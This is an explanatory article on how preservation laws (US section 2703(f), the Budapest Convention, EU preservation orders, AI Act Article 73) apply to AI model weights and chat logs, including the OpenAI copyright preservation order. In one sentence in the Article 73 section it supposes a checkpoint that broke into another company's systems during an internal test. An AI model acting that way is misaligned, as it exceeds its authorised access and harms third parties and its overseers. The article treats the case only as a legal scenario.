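A company under investigation may not want to keep evidence against itself, and its cloud provider has little reason to keep files that the customer has deleted. The law can require either of them to preserve data. However, legislators wrote most of these laws with emails and customer records in mind, and it is often unclear how far they apply to AI models.

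### Keeping data and handing it over

A preservation order requires someone to keep data, while a production order requires them to hand it over. Preserving data doesn't reveal it to anyone new, so the authorities can usually get a preservation order faster and with less evidence.

Under 18 U.S.C. 2703, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a US agency can have a cloud provider preserve a customer's files just by asking, but to read them it generally needs either a warrant, or a subpoena or court order with notice to the customer. A court will grant such an order only if the agency presents specific facts suggesting that the data is relevant to a criminal investigation.

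Investigators could therefore have a checkpoint preserved on the first day and take several weeks to get permission to examine it. They need that permission unless the company cooperates. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that AI companies have no standard procedure for disclosing evidence to outside investigators.

### US preservation requests

Section 2703(f) lets any "governmental entity", including state and local agencies, require a provider to take "all necessary steps" to preserve evidence in its possession. No court has to approve the request. A request covers only records that already exist, according to the USENIX conference slide *§ 2703(f) Requests to Preserve*. If an agency sends a request on Monday and a training program saves a new checkpoint on Tuesday, the agency has to send another request to preserve that checkpoint.

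The provider must keep the data for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request. The law doesn't mention a second renewal, so investigators should aim to have a warrant or court order within those 180 days.

These requests bind communication services and "remote computing services", which broadly means companies that store or process data for customers. Google Cloud would have to preserve a customer's bucket, but an engineer wouldn't have to preserve a copy on a laptop. An AI company that keeps its own checkpoints on its own servers probably wouldn't have to preserve them either.

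Under a separate section of the U.S. Code, added in 2018, a provider's duties to preserve and disclose data cover any data it controls, wherever the data is stored. A U.S. agency could therefore ask AWS to preserve records in Germany. In some cases, a provider can ask a court to cancel a demand for disclosure if complying would break another country's law, but it must preserve the data while the court decides.

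Under the U.S. Code's *Backup preservation*, an agency that uses a subpoena or court order can also require the provider to make a backup copy within two business days, without first telling the customer. But if Google received such an order on the Thursday in the worked example, it could comply by making the copy on Monday, after the soft-deleted August checkpoint had expired on Saturday. Investigators should give the expiry time in any request and ask the provider to confirm that it can act before then.

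The ACLU, a civil liberties group, argues in *The Government Cannot Force E-mail Companies to Copy and Save Your Account* that investigators overuse section 2703(f). It says investigators regularly have providers copy tens or hundreds of thousands of private accounts in case the data is needed later, and often take much longer than 90 days to return with a warrant. It adds that the US constitution allows an urgent seizure without a warrant only if there is probable cause and the evidence is likely to disappear before investigators can get one. A checkpoint about to expire would meet the second condition more clearly than most email accounts do.

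### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), known as the Budapest Convention, requires its roughly 80 member countries to give their own authorities certain powers, but it doesn't bind companies directly. Article 16 covers the quick preservation of stored data, especially data that might soon be lost or changed. Each country decides which authorities can order preservation. An order can last up to 90 days, and countries may allow renewals.

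Article 16 applies to any person who has or controls the data, so it could cover an AI company's own servers or an engineer's laptop. It also requires countries to be able to keep a preservation order secret. Section 2703(f) has no secrecy requirement, even though a company that learned its provider was preserving one copy of a model could destroy the others.

The order has to specify the data, and "all copies of the model" might be too vague. An inventory like the one described earlier would help investigators write an order that covers what they need.

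Article 29 deals with data in another member country:

1. The investigating country sends a request that identifies the offence, the data and, if possible, who holds it. Every member has a contact point that is open 24 hours a day.
2. The other country has the data preserved for at least 60 days.
3. The investigating country makes a formal request for the data itself. The other country must keep the data preserved until it decides on that request.

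A country can refuse to preserve the data if it considers the offence political, or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. A government that saw an AI model as a strategic asset might use the security exception. If the company cooperates, investigators may not need the other government's help, because Article 32 lets them access data in another member country with the consent of somebody who has the legal authority to disclose it.

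None of this stops anyone from using the model. Article 19, on search and seizure, comes much closer to a freeze because it requires countries to let their authorities copy data, keep it intact and make it inaccessible in the original system. But this power covers only computers in the country's own territory, so it couldn't block a replica abroad.

### European Preservation Orders

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023) has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets authorities in one EU country send a preservation order to a provider in another without going through that country's government. Under Article 1, as published by EU Monitor, these orders apply "regardless of the location of the data".

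EUR-Lex's official summary *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings* says that judges and courts can issue the orders, and that public prosecutors can also issue them for the least intrusive types of data. The summary discusses preservation and production orders together here, so the limit on prosecutors may apply only to production orders. The orders can be used only in criminal cases, including to enforce some prison sentences.

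The regulation covers companies that offer communication, storage or processing services in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere. A provider must preserve the data immediately and keep it for 60 days, and the authority can extend this by 30 days. The duty then ends unless the authority has taken steps to obtain the data. Fines for disobeying can reach 2% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover.

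A production order gives the provider ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency. The provider must also preserve the data as soon as it receives the order, so investigators who already qualify for a production order don't need a separate preservation order.

The main powers compare as follows:

| Power | Who can use it | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | Does it reach other countries? |
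|---|---|---|---|---|
| US request under section 2703(f) | Any federal, state or local agency | Communication and cloud providers | 90 days, plus 90 if renewed | Yes, for communications and customer records the provider controls |
| Budapest Convention, Article 16 | Authorities chosen by each country | Anyone who has or controls the data | Up to 90 days, renewable if national law allows | Depends on national law |
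| Budapest Convention, Article 29 | One member country asking another | The other country, which then acts against the holder | At least 60 days, then until a decision on handing over the data | Yes, in other member countries |
| European Preservation Order | Judges, courts and some prosecutors | Providers offering services in the EU | 60 days, plus 30 if extended | Yes |

### Whether these powers cover model weights

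None of these laws mentions model weights, and whether they cover weights seems unsettled. The Budapest Convention has the most helpful wording. Weights easily fit its definition of "computer data", which covers any representation of facts, information or concepts that a computer can process, including programs.

In US law, the phrase "records and other evidence" seems broad enough to include a checkpoint that a customer keeps with a cloud provider. The rule on data abroad is narrower. It covers only the contents of communications and information about customers, and a provider could argue that a checkpoint is neither. An agency could reply that section 2703 covers files that customers send electronically for storage, and even material that the provider's computers create by processing those files, which might include a model trained in the cloud.

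The EU summary gives emails, text messages and traffic data as examples of electronic evidence. Model weights would probably have to count as "content data", which the summary mentions but doesn't define.

Preservation requests cover user data more clearly than model weights, because prompts and account records are close to what legislators had in mind. Investigators could therefore have an AI company's chat logs preserved but face a dispute over the model that generated the replies. To reduce this risk, a request should name the weights, their bucket, version IDs and any snapshots. If the AI company stores the model itself rather than with a cloud provider, a search warrant or an order under Article 16 would be safer than a request designed for service providers.

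### Duties after an AI incident

The EU's AI Act creates a duty that applies without any order. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (usually its developer) to report and investigate serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes (paragraph 6).

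Under the EU AI Act, if an AI system that screens job applicants causes a serious incident, its developer must tell the authorities before overwriting the model with a retrained version to see whether the fault disappears. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* gives the reporting deadline as 15 days in most cases, 10 if somebody has died, and 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes that the first report can be incomplete, so the developer could send a short one and start changing the model hours later.

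Paragraph 6 also doesn't require the developer to keep a copy. It restricts investigations but not routine clean-up, so a lifecycle rule could still delete the checkpoint.

The provision probably has no practical effect yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them. That regulation came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

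It is less clear whether the amendment postponed Article 73 itself, which is in a different chapter from the main high-risk rules. This may not matter much, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them don't apply yet.

Many AI models will fall outside Article 73 even then. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates general-purpose models separately. Article 73 covers systems on the EU market, so it would probably not apply to a checkpoint that broke into another company's systems during an internal test.

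US state laws on frontier AI have so far concentrated on reporting. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act also requires incident reports. As signed in 2025, neither law required a developer to preserve the checkpoint involved. Legislatures may have amended these laws or passed others since, so a company should check the current law.

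### The OpenAI preservation order

In 2025, a US court required OpenAI to preserve a very large amount of data for a copyright infringement lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other news organisations. They alleged, among other things, that people used ChatGPT to read their articles without paying, and wanted to examine its conversation logs. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days after users deleted them.

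On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied from then on, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. In January, Wang had refused to order "wholesale preservation" but had asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the deleted chats. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without an order.

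OpenAI objected the next day in a letter to the judge (OpenAI, 2025). It said the order stopped it from honoring users' requests to delete conversations, such as one about a relative's health or immigration status. It also said compliance would require significant engineering work.

The dispute was largely about sampling. OpenAI had kept tens of billions of other conversations, far too many to read, so both sides expected to analyse a sample. OpenAI argued that it didn't need the deleted chats for this. On 16 May, Wang refused to reconsider the order, describing a hypothetical user who gets around the newspaper's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. If many users did this, the remaining chats would be unrepresentative.

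A larger sample wouldn't fix that problem. Suppose users delete 10% of chats, and copied articles appear in 10 of every 100,000 deleted chats but 1 of every 100,000 others. The true rate across all chats is 1.9 per 100,000. A sample of the remaining chats would give about 1 per 100,000, however many chats it included.

In a formal objection in June, OpenAI (2025) replied that the news organisations had no evidence that users deleted chats selectively, and had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims. This is a strong privacy argument, since nearly all the affected users had nothing to do with the case. But the other 0.006% could still be 600,000 conversations in every 10 billion, so the argument is weaker on the value of the evidence.

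OpenAI had a better argument about its API, which businesses use to build the company's models into their own products. API customers couldn't delete individual logs to hide something, because OpenAI erased the logs on a fixed 30-day schedule. The court kept the API under the order anyway.

On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright.

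According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or businesses whose agreements meant that OpenAI never stored their data. OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access. This nearly froze the chats, though the order didn't stop anyone from using the models that had produced them.

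The duty to keep saving new data ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) approved it on 9 October, with these terms:

- OpenAI could go back to deleting most new chats as usual.
- It had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.
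- It had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to a list of website domains named by the news organisations, wherever the requests came from.

Later that month, OpenAI said it was still storing data from April to September 2025. The order dates from May, but chats that users deleted in the second half of April would still have been within the 30-day period when the order arrived.

OpenAI also said in October that it wasn't handing this data to the newspaper or the court. Whether it had to produce logs was a separate question, and in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

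Even without a specific order, a company in a US lawsuit has to take "reasonable steps" to preserve relevant data. The agreement left that duty in place. For an AI company, this could mean turning off checkpoint rotation as soon as it expects a lawsuit about a model's behaviour.

### Preservation and the right to erasure

The OpenAI order put the company in a difficult position with users in Europe. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. It has several exceptions, and two are especially relevant to a freeze:

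- The company needs the data to comply with a legal obligation under EU law or the law of an EU country.
- The company needs the data to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.

A European Preservation Order should fit the first exception, because it comes from EU law. An order from a New York court doesn't, so OpenAI would have had to rely mainly on the second, which covers only data necessary for the claims. OpenAI was telling the court that the deleted chats weren't necessary.

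When users asked whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said that it was complying because it had to follow the law, and that the demand didn't meet its privacy standards. Neither OpenAI's reply nor Wang's two orders in May settled the question. The October agreement removed most of the conflict by letting OpenAI delete the European data it had set aside.

The same conflict could arise over a training dataset. Suppose investigators need a frozen dataset that contains medical records, and a patient asks the company to erase theirs. Deleting the record would change the dataset's hash and might remove evidence. The company could more easily justify refusing if it had a written order and could show that the investigators needed that particular record.

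Article 18 of the GDPR also provides an option between deleting data and using it normally, which resembles a freeze. People can sometimes require a company to "restrict" their data, which means the company may store it but can generally use it only with their consent or for legal claims. A company that has to keep personal data as evidence could apply the same limits voluntarily by taking the dataset out of training and letting only the legal team and investigators open it.

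These exceptions apply only while the data is needed, so a legal hold that the legal team can remove suits personal data better than a long compliance lock.
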